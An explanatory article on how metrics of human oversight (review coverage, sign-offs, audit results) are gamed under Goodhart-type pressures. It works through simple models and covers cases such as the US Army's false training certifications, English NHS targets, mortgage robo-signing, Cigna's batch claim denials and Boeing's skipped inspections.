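# Goodhart effects on metrics of human oversight

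## Oversight metrics and how they come apart from checking

Human oversight means that people monitor a piece of work, judge whether it is right and step in when it is not. The work may come from other people, as when a senior accountant reviews a junior's entries, or from software, including AI systems. Outsiders can rarely see oversight happen, so managers and regulators ask for an *oversight metric*, a number meant to show that people check work, such as the percentage of files reviewed or releases approved. Once an organisation rewards or blames people by that number, they can find ways to raise it without checking more, and sometimes while checking less.

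Most oversight metrics belong to one of three families. *Review coverage* is the share of items with at least one recorded review. A *sign-off* is a recorded approval by a named person, and organisations report how many items have one. An *audit result* is a score or a count of findings from someone further removed from the work, who examines a sample of it or its records. In software, all three can apply to a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program that its author submits for review before anyone merges it. The hosting platform logs who approved the change and whether the reviewer wrote anything. An approval with no written comment is a *silent approval*.

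All of these metrics count records that checking leaves behind, but a glance can leave the same record as a careful examination. In a *checkbox review*, the reviewer produces the required record without doing the examination it is supposed to reflect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on automated decision-making. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and contrasts this with procedural formality and symbolic gesture.

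Organisations have decent reasons for counting traces anyway. The data are already in a log or a filing system, so the count costs little, and it is easy to understand. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists cost, availability and simplicity among the properties that metric designers have to weigh, and warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. Counting a programmer's lines of code, for example, is easier than judging how well the code performs. A count is also defensible, because after a failure an organisation can show a court or an insurer a dated signature, but it has no comparable way to show that the signatory was paying attention.

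People mostly care about the *detection rate*, the share of defective items that a review catches when it takes place. Organisations seldom observe this rate because computing it requires knowing how many defective items went into the review, and they usually rely on the review itself to find those items.

### Coverage, detection and what gets through

An *escape* is a defective item that passes review. Suppose that N items arrive, that a share p of them is defective, that reviewers look at a share c (the coverage) and that they catch a share d of the defective items they look at (the detection rate). There are N × p defective items. A share c of these comes before a reviewer, who catches a share d, so review removes N × p × c × d of them. The rest get through:

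escapes = N × p × (1 − c × d)

The formula counts defective items that nobody reviewed along with those that a reviewer passed, since both leave the process in the same condition. Coverage and detection enter only as a product, so complete coverage cannot make up for a detection rate near zero. With 1,000 items and a defect share of 5 per cent, 50 items are defective:

| Coverage | Detection rate | Defects caught | Escapes |
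| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 50% | 60% | 15 | 35 |
| 100% | 4% | 2 | 48 |
| No review | – | 0 | 50 |

On a dashboard that shows only coverage, the reviewers who let 20 defects through and the inattentive reviewers who let 48 through both score 100 per cent. The reviewers who looked at half the items score 50 per cent, yet they let through 13 fewer defects than the inattentive reviewers. If reviewers who check half the items detect 60 per cent of the defects in them, reviewers who check every item must detect more than 30 per cent to catch more defects. So a manager who doubles coverage without adding reviewing hours halves the time for each item, and more defects get through if the detection rate falls by more than half.

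The formula assumes that defects are as common among reviewed items as among the rest, and that the recorded share of reviewed items is accurate. These assumptions often fail in practice. If reviewers choose short, easy items, and those have fewer defects, more defects escape than the formula predicts. If someone records a review that never happened, the recorded share is too high.

An organisation cannot work out its reviewers' detection rate from the number of defects they catch, because that number also depends on how many defects there were. A reviewer who finds two defects in 1,000 items may have caught 4 per cent of 50 defects, or every defect in a batch that had only two. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ordinary review record. One source is a *planted error*, a known defect added to the review stream to see whether reviewers catch it. Another is a *back-check*,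 a second, independent examination of an already checked item to test the first checker.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Several people have argued that a measure becomes less reliable when people rely on it, though they meant somewhat different things. The British economist Charles Goodhart was talking about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for a measure of the money supply that they could steer to control inflation, and each tended to choose the one with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his own account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain part of the breakdown, but he found it remarkable that it seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked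 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Goodhart intended his law as a humorous, throwaway line, and he says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but it is still quite a precise warning about oversight. A firm may find that teams with higher review coverage have fewer escapes. That finding describes teams that nobody was pushing to raise coverage, and it may not hold once the firm starts pushing them. Goodhart adds that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, so they may hold back when they notice manipulation. A head of compliance who reports coverage to the board is in much the same position.

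Campbell's law comes from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, who Manheim thinks probably reached the idea first. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about processes goes beyond Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Police could raise it by not recording complaints, which made the statistic misleading. They could also corrupt the justice process itself by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to many unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed. A review quota can likewise make the coverage figure misleading and lead careful reviewers to stop reading carefully.

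The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the most familiar wording in 1997, when she wrote about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was that the more everyone expects a good degree class, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without anyone cheating. If every team in a company reports full coverage, the figure no longer helps identify the team whose reviews are poor. Strathern's wording is broader than Goodhart's or Campbell's and the easiest to overstate, since a target can weaken a measure without making it worthless. A *Goodhart effect* is therefore the weakening of the link between a measure and what it stands for once people use the measure as a target.

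### Assurance as the product

These laws assume that somebody wanted the measure to be informative. Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, suggested in *The Audit Society* (1997) that this may not be true of audits. In his account, auditors often examine an organisation's own system of controls rather than the work itself, and they produce assurance, a statement that lets other people stop worrying. Organisations rearrange their records to give auditors something to examine. It remains hard to test whether the assurance is deserved, and a scandal tends to bring demands for more auditing.

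Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, found something similar in higher education, where audit seemed to test academics' performance while "everyone knows" that it tested how amenable they were to audit. If Power is right, a coverage figure with no connection to detection may still satisfy its readers, and there will be little pressure to fix it. Power did expect government by metrics to end before long, but Newfield (2015), in *The Limits of the Numerical*, calls this the only false note he has found in Power's book.

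### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a proxy and a goal can break. It considers a regulator, meaning anyone who uses a metric to guide decisions, who cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and so selects on a proxy M. The paper's examples involve subjects such as wind speeds and school tests, but the mechanisms also apply to oversight.

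**Regressional Goodhart** appears in the simplest model, M = G + noise. Selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for favorable noise. Suppose a hospital group picks the five clinics with the best audit scores out of sixty. Some of the five check their work well, and some had auditors who happened to draw tidy files, so their checking is probably worse overall than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls it seemingly the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, since Bayesian reasoning lets one discount a high score in advance.

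How mild the effect is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same basic model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are not especially rare, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A count of reviews completed per day could plausibly behave like this if the software lets reviewers approve files in bulk, because the reviewers who do so would have the highest counts.

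In the **extremal** form, selection pushes the metric beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. A firm may have seen fewer errors escape review as coverage rose from 40 to 70 per cent, because reviewers had hours to spare. At 100 per cent with the same staff, they have none, and the old relationship no longer applies. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) offers a way to locate the boundary. Its measure is the number of claims that arrive, multiplied by the time needed to check one properly and divided by the checking capacity. If 1,000 items need half an hour each and the reviewers have 250 hours, the result is 2, and at most half of the items can get a proper check, whatever the coverage figure. The model is theoretical and concerns scientific papers, but any review process has limited hours. Reviewers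 will run out sooner wherever volume grows faster than reviewing time, as it may when AI writes the code.

In **causal** Goodhart effects, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and checking. In the simplest case, the regulator changes the metric directly and nothing else. For example, a manager worried about low coverage might have the software record a review whenever somebody opens a file. Coverage rises immediately, but nobody reads more than before. The manager may sincerely believe that people who open files read them, which was perhaps true when opening a file earned no credit.

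In **adversarial** Goodhart effects, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, together with the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax data against welfare claims to recover overpayments, is a documented case involving oversight. Staff were formally responsible for validating the automated debt notices. EDPS recounts that investigations found many employees processed the notices without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put volume above accuracy. The reviews became less meaningful even though the targets were for output, not for reviews. Models of incentives can partly predict how far people will go in such a setting, since that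 depends on what they stand to gain.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, since Goodhart was describing a relationship that collapsed when it was used for control, not the luck that helps produce a top score. The first matters more for oversight, because "adversarial" covers both a clerk who hurries because of a quota and a contractor who forges a signature, and an organisation has to treat the two differently.

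### Fraud, lawful gaming and drift

*Gaming* means improving a metric in ways that do not improve what it is meant to measure, whether or not they break a rule. Fraud is gaming that relies on a false record, such as a signature attesting that someone read a file they never opened. Investigators can sometimes prove fraud from other records, for example an access log.

Lawful gaming leaves records that are accurate but incomplete. English hospitals had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* summarises Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on how managers met it: hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations for the period of measurement, kept patients waiting in ambulance queues until managers were sure of seeing them in time, and put trolleys in hallways and redesignated them as beds. Whether a trolley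 may count as a bed depends on the definition. An auditor who compares the figures with the records may find nothing wrong, because the discrepancy is between the records and the care patients received.

Drift can happen without anyone intending it. EDPS notes that people who supervise a system that rarely fails tend to become less vigilant over time, so the detection rate can fall while coverage stays the same. Manheim describes "strategy surrogation", in which managers also drift by forgetting that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treating it as the goal. Drift is hard to recognise from the numbers. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure could come from officers who weighed each case and found the system usually right, or from officers who had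 stopped weighing cases.

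## Predicting how a metric will be gamed before adopting it

Gaming is easier to foresee than to recognise afterwards. Before a metric exists, nobody has anything to hide, and the people it will apply to can often explain how they would game it. In what Manheim calls "pre-gaming", designers imagine how people could game a proposed metric, then change the metric or the rewards attached to it. This resembles a "pre-mortem", in which a team assumes its plan has failed and works out why. Manheim warns that teams often do this badly.

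It helps to put the same questions about everyone who benefits from a higher number. What do they gain, what is the cheapest way for them to raise it, and who would notice if they did? Suppose that a bank uses software to draft replies to complaints and wants a person to review every reply before it goes out. The bank plans to report its review coverage to a regulator. The answers might look like this:

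| Who benefits | What they gain | Cheapest way to raise the figure | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | No reprimand, and more time for other work | Approve replies without opening them | A colleague who rechecks the same replies |
| Team manager | A good appraisal | Send the queue to whoever approves fastest | The team, which may have nobody to tell |
| Bank | Evidence for the regulator and the courts | Reclassify some replies as routine notices that need no review | An outsider who can see the notices |
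| Regulator | Evidence that its rules work | Accept the bank's figure without testing it | Journalists or legislators, usually after a scandal |

If a proper check takes eight minutes, an approval without one takes five seconds, and both leave the same record, honest reviewers are at a large disadvantage. The bank can reduce it by giving reviewers more time or by making the shortcut riskier. Manheim also suggests asking who can change the data, which matters a great deal if reviewers fill in their own logs. But he cautions against blocking each predicted trick with a rule about how people must work. A five-minute minimum per reply would stop instant approvals, but it would also waste time on trivial replies, and some reviewers would leave the file open while they did something else.

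Designers are most likely to be too generous when filling in the last column. People will expose gaming only if they can see more than the number and won't be worse off for reporting it. Bevan and Hood (2006) note in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, that the supervisors of Soviet enterprises cared about the same indicators as the enterprises did, so they knowingly tolerated gaming or even encouraged it. Auditors who depend on their clients for fees have a similar conflict of interest.

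Bevan and Hood also describe three patterns of gaming from Soviet planning that a designer can look for in advance. The first is the ratchet effect, in which managers have a reason to hold back because this year's result sets next year's target. A team that reaches 90 per cent coverage may stop there for fear of having to reach 95. The second is the threshold effect, in which a fixed target can lead teams that were already above it to slip back towards it. The third is output distortion, in which people may meet the target at the expense of anything it leaves out.

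How much gaming occurs depends on the people involved. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints", who report their own failings, from "honest triers", who neither advertise their failings nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the organisation's aims but game the system when they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to conceal what they do. A designer rarely knows how many of each there are, and the mix can change. Honest triers who see gamers collect the rewards may start gaming too, so it is risky to adopt a metric that relies on staff staying honest.

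### Why rewarding what can be measured may backfire

Output distortion can occur even when everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests do not cover them.

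The same model fits a reviewer. Let *a* be the effort spent completing and recording reviews, and *b* the effort spent examining the items. The employer sees only a count of recorded reviews, x = a + noise, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *s* for each unit of x.

The reviewer puts more effort into recording until the bonus for one more unit of effort is only just worth the time and tedium. Examination earns no bonus, so they do only as much as they are willing to do for its own sake. That amount can be more than zero, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a special incentive.

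Now suppose that the employer raises the bonus. The reviewer records more reviews. If recording and examining compete for the same attention, examining becomes more costly to the reviewer and they do less of it. Let *k* be the amount of examination lost for each additional unit of recording. If a unit of recording is worth V_a to the employer and a unit of examination is worth V_b, the best bonus is:

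s = (V_a − k × V_b) / (1 + risk term)

The risk term grows with the noise in the count and with the reviewer's dislike of an uncertain income, so it reduces the best bonus. The numerator is what the employer gains from more recording, minus the value of the examination it displaces. Suppose a unit of recording is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of examination, and a unit of examination is worth 3. The numerator is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the best bonus is below zero, which in practice means not rewarding recorded reviews. A more accurate count would not change this, because noise affects only the denominator.

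Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result for a contractor who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to her. The contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how he divides them between speed and detail, so on a fixed price he divides them as she asks. Once she offers a bonus for speed, however small, every hour spent on detail costs him money, so he puts all his hours into speed and the job is worth nothing. The fixed price is therefore the best contract, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

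The extreme response comes from assuming that hours are perfectly interchangeable. Real reviewers may respond less extremely because they have professional pride and colleagues who may see their work. The direction of the effect also depends on whether the tasks compete. If a reviewer must summarise an item to record a review, and writing the summary makes faults easier to spot, then *k* is negative and the case for rewarding coverage becomes stronger. So a designer should find out whether recording a review helps with checking or only takes time away from it.

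Some evidence supports the model, though it does not come from oversight. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies which found that the difficulty of measuring individual salespeople's results best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. They also note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales. Both patterns fit the idea that employers weaken incentives when important work is hard to measure, but they could have other explanations.

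An employer can also protect unmeasured work without paying for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that limiting competing tasks can substitute for a reward, and that giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another can help. A bank could give a clerk a speed target for keeping the review queue moving and set no quota for the reviewers. This works only if the clerk cannot pressure the reviewers to work faster.

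Another option is to reward people for reaching an adequate level but not for exceeding it. Manheim thinks this can reduce the pressure to push a metric too far, but he cites Steven Shorrock's warning that a limit can itself become a target. In Shorrock's example, airlines began scheduling their crews close to the legal maximum for duty hours.

### When a coverage target does harm

The multitask model does not by itself show how much examination reviewers can give up before they catch fewer defects. That depends on how the chance of finding a defect grows with time. Suppose that a reviewer has 360 minutes for 360 items, of which 18 are defective, and that the detection rate after *t* minutes with an item is:

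d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10)

The detection rate is about 10 per cent after one minute and about 63 per cent after ten. If the reviewer spends one minute on every item, they catch about 18 × 0.095 = 1.7 defects. If they spend ten minutes on each of 36 randomly chosen items, those items contain 1.8 defects on average, and they catch about 1.8 × 0.63 = 1.1. Reviewing every item catches more defects because each additional minute on an item adds less than the one before.

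Now suppose the reviewer needs two minutes to understand an item before finding any flaw in it. The detection rate is zero for the first two minutes and 1 − exp(−(t − 2)/10) after that. A reviewer who spends one minute per item now catches nothing, while one who spends ten minutes on each of 36 items still catches about 1.0 flawed items.

| Minutes per item | Items reviewed | Coverage | Defects caught, no time needed to understand | Defects caught, two minutes needed |
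| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 360 | 100% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 33% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 72 | 20% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 36 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 18 | 5% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With fixed hours, the number of defects caught is proportional to d(t)/t, where d(t) is the detection rate at t minutes per item. A coverage target does harm when it pushes the time per item below the point where this ratio is highest. If understanding an item takes two minutes, the ratio peaks at just under eight minutes per item, or about 13 per cent coverage. A 50 per cent target would leave two minutes per item, all of it needed for understanding, so the reviewer would catch nothing. If understanding takes no time, the ratio keeps rising as the time per item falls, so a higher target always helps, at least while the reviewer uses the time to look.

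Reviewers may understand short, standard forms almost immediately. They are much more likely to need an initial period of reading for a change to an unfamiliar program, so a coverage target is more dangerous there. The designer can roughly estimate this period by asking reviewers how long it takes before they can say anything useful about a typical item.

The example leaves out some things that could change the answer. Authors may take more care if they know that someone will look at everything, which favours full coverage. But a reviewer who can tell which items are risky can check those instead of choosing at random. Even if understanding takes no time, spending ten minutes on each of 36 items beats spending one minute on each of all 360 if the chosen items are at least about one and a half times as likely as average to be defective.

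Neither way of spending the six hours catches many defects. In the best case in the table, about 16 of the 18 still escape. To catch half of them at full coverage, the reviewer would need about seven minutes per item, or seven times the hours, even if understanding each item took no time.

### Certifying what nobody had time to do

The US Army set more requirements than its officers had time to meet, and the officers certified that they had met them anyway. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study published by the US Army War College, cites a 2002 count which found that company commanders had to provide 297 days of training in 256 available training days. If none of the training overlapped, a commander who did nothing else could complete only 86 per cent of it. In 2012 the Army's Inspector General examined units preparing for deployment at 16 locations and found that companies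 could not complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of them.

To learn what officers reported in these circumstances, Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with some civilians. Many at first denied ever filing a false report, but after about 20 minutes they tended to start talking about "checking the box" and "pencil-whipping". One captain described a squad of nine in which the cleverest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. Another said his unit had met a quarterly requirement for sexual assault training by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them not to touch girls.

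Each of those records would have counted towards full compliance. The Pentagon staff officers who received the compliance data told Wong and Gerras that they knew it was wrong, and some had submitted such data themselves in earlier posts. Officers could seldom realistically report a shortfall. One pointed out that if every other company commander reported full completion of an hour-long course, the one who truthfully reported 85 per cent would look like the only failure. In the terms of the bank's table, officers could damage their careers by reporting honestly, while false reports carried almost no risk because the people best placed to notice them had little reason to object.

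Wong and Gerras argue that repetition made false sign-offs easier. An officer may feel uneasy about signing for a counselling session that never took place, but after many such signatures the decision no longer feels like an ethical one, which they call "ethical fading". This is a reason for designers to require few sign-offs, since a signature that people give routinely for trivial matters may come to mean less on serious ones. Wong and Gerras recommend, among other things, that a central authority vet the total load of requirements, and that sampling or auditing replace an officer's word more often on minor matters. They also suggest that leaders should aim for full compliance everywhere but accept a report of 85 per cent in some areas.

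The study cannot establish how common false certification was, because it relies on discussions rather than a representative survey or a comparison of certificates with what units did. Its most striking stories come from individual officers. The shortage of time is better documented, and anyone could have found it in advance by adding up the days that the requirements took. Each requirement probably looked reasonable to the office that issued it. The designer of a new review target can easily make the same mistake by counting the hours that the reviews need but forgetting everything else that the reviewers must do.

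### Targets that worked and were gamed

Targets do not always fail. The best-known counterexample is the English National Health Service (NHS) from 2001 to 2005. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the regime, which it calls "targets and terror". Each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other services, received a published rating of zero to three stars. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which mattered most, and managers of trusts that did badly were more likely to lose their jobs.

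Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, although more people were using the departments. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but after the target became important to their star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

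Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland offer a comparison with England because their health services had no star ratings, no public "naming and shaming" and no direct rewards or sanctions linked to performance assessment. Bevan and Hood compared the share of patients on waiting lists who had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. By the end of March 2003, England reported virtually no patients waiting that long. The figure was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, and waiting times in those countries had generally not improved. The four countries differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the targets, but it makes it harder to attribute England's improvement to a UK-wide trend.

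Gaming went well beyond the queues of ambulances and the redesignated trolleys. An inspection body found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some of the data had a spike at eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a gradual decline. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The worst harm occurred at a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

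Bevan and Hood say that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because no one systematically audited the data, much of which came from the trusts themselves. They call this the "audit hole", and suggest that a suspicious reader might see it as a government choosing not to look. Patient surveys provide a partial check. According to official figures, 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Even so, the survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that some of the improvement reached patients. LSE, Bevan's own university, quotes a more confident verdict from Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked by focusing managers' efforts on waiting times.

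Whether to adopt a target therefore depends on what would happen without one. In England, a target that some trusts gamed may well have served patients better than the long waits that persisted elsewhere in the United Kingdom. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of trusts, so many others may have met the targets by working differently. But an average improvement can hide serious losses, such as those of the eye patients.

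The case for waiting-time targets does not transfer easily to review coverage. A shorter wait benefits a patient whatever the hospital's motives, but a recorded review has little value if nobody examined the item. The star ratings were also a worse guide to less visible qualities. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. Patients could also report how long they had waited, whereas a bank's customers cannot tell whether anyone read a letter before it was sent. A survey of customers therefore could not expose a gap between the bank's coverage figure and the checking its staff did.

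## Recognising sign-offs given without a check

In a few cases, sworn testimony, internal records or direct observation have shown what people did before they signed. For example, an insurer's doctors signed without ever opening the patients' files, and surgical teams recorded a whole checklist as done after going through only part of it.

### Mortgage affidavits signed in bulk

In many US states, a lender must go to court before foreclosing on a home. A judge may rule without a trial if the lender supplies an affidavit, a sworn written statement, showing what the borrower owes. In 2010, homeowners' lawyers questioned employees who signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo. The employees' testimony drew attention to "robo-signing". In *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems*, the Congressional Research Service describes this practice as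 having a small number of people sign a large number of affidavits and other legal documents.

Jeffrey Stephan, whose testimony set off the scandal, ran a team of 14 at GMAC and was the only one of them authorised to sign. *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (Maine District Court, 2010) concerns an affidavit in which he swore that he had custody and control of the loan records and that a true copy of the borrower's note was attached. He could not remember signing it, so the homeowner's lawyer asked about his usual practice.

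Stephan said that he compared the balance, interest, late charges and escrow with the company's computer system, and looked at the borrower's name and at whether he had authority to sign. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached, and he agreed that he did not know whether anything besides the amounts and the due date was true. The affidavit claimed a much wider check than the one he described. He also never appeared before the notary who certified his signature. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that he "never read the paperwork", but this goes further than the transcript.

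Even the narrow check is doubtful. Stephan said the workload was about 400 documents a day and that one of these affidavits took five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. Some were deeds and other papers that may have gone faster, but an eight-hour day allows an average of only 72 seconds per document. Anyone who knew the daily volume and the number of signers could have done this calculation without seeing an affidavit.

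Bonuses do not explain the gap, because Stephan testified that neither his own output nor his department's affected his pay. He believed that he was following company policy. A colleague had trained him for three days without written materials, and he had no quality-assurance training. He relied on outside lawyers to get the documents right, and his staff did not verify them either. ProPublica quotes a signer at Chase who testified that she had no personal knowledge of the documents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Because several people handled each document, each could assume that someone else had checked it.

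Stephan had already admitted much of this in a Florida case in December 2009. After the Maine testimony, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states. It said in a public statement, reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), that foreclosure began only after many months of missed payments and failed attempts at a solution. That is a reasonable point, since a worthless affidavit can still describe a real debt, but Stephan knew that judges relied on the affidavits to tell real debts from mistaken ones.

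ProPublica later found that GMAC still relied on documents Stephan had signed. In one later case, the company had no proof that a defunct lender had transferred a mortgage to it. No transfer had been made, but an employee proposed a sworn statement that the transfer document had existed and been lost. It is unclear whether any court received such a statement.

### Insurance claims denied in batches

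Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had doctors sign off on decisions that software had already made. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature and stated that the treatment was not medically necessary. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that for many claims the doctor had not opened the file.

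The system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. When the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

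The pressure to skip a real review came from its cost. Former Cigna executives said that rejecting a claim the usual way, after a nurse and then a doctor had looked at it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test. PxDx made small denials worthwhile by removing nearly all of the review cost. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. The usual review would have cost more than that. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

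Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. He defended the system, arguing that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that checking each one by hand would only add expense.

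Patients and regulators take a doctor's signature to mean that somebody applied medical judgement to the case. If the list is right and the codes are accurate, a doctor who opens the file may change very little, and an insurer could then argue openly for automatic denials instead of having doctors sign them. But the list can be wrong for a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test itself had revealed one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

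His appeal was unusual, as Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to contest a PxDx denial. If patients with wrongly denied claims appealed at that rate, 19 out of 20 mistakes would never be reviewed, and a low number of successful appeals would be very weak evidence of accuracy. Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. A congressional letter to Cigna cited an overturn rate of about 80 per cent for a different kind of denial, which ProPublica identifies as refusals to authorise treatment in advance. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who wrote the letter, said only that the figure would be worrying if it were "at all illustrative" of PxDx.

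Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they accuse Cigna of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others go forward. The judge assessed only whether the claims were legally plausible and did not decide whether Cigna had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

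### Factory inspections

Signing off without a check was part of the procedure at GMAC and Cigna, but it broke company rules at Boeing's factory in South Carolina. In April 2024 the head of the 787 programme told staff that several people had recorded a required test as complete without performing it. The test concerned the join between the wings and the body of the aircraft, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires inspections to confirm adequate electrical bonding and grounding. *Boeing faces new FAA probe* (Johnson, 2024) reports that a worker had noticed something irregular and told his manager. Boeing then informed the FAA, which opened an investigation into whether employees had falsified records. Boeing's engineers concluded that flights were in no immediate danger, though the company had to plan how to deal with aircraft already in service.

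Boeing's announcement did not explain why the workers skipped the test, but schedule pressure is an obvious possibility. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that in a company survey the following month, only 47 per cent of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards despite the schedule. The survey covered about 2,100 manufacturing staff and had no question about this test, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it. The same memorandum notes that in parts of two other sites, Boeing let production staff inspect their own work, which the FAA acknowledged looked like an inherent conflict of interest.

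Evidence of schedule pressure on a sign-off is clearer at Boeing's 737 factory. The FAA lets some Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf, provided that they act independently of the company's commercial goals. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports an FAA finding that another employee pressed one of these delegates to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The delegate had already examined the aircraft and decided that it did not meet the standards, so the pressure was to disregard the result of a check that had worked. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for this and other violations. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the company could easily absorb the fine as a cost of doing business.

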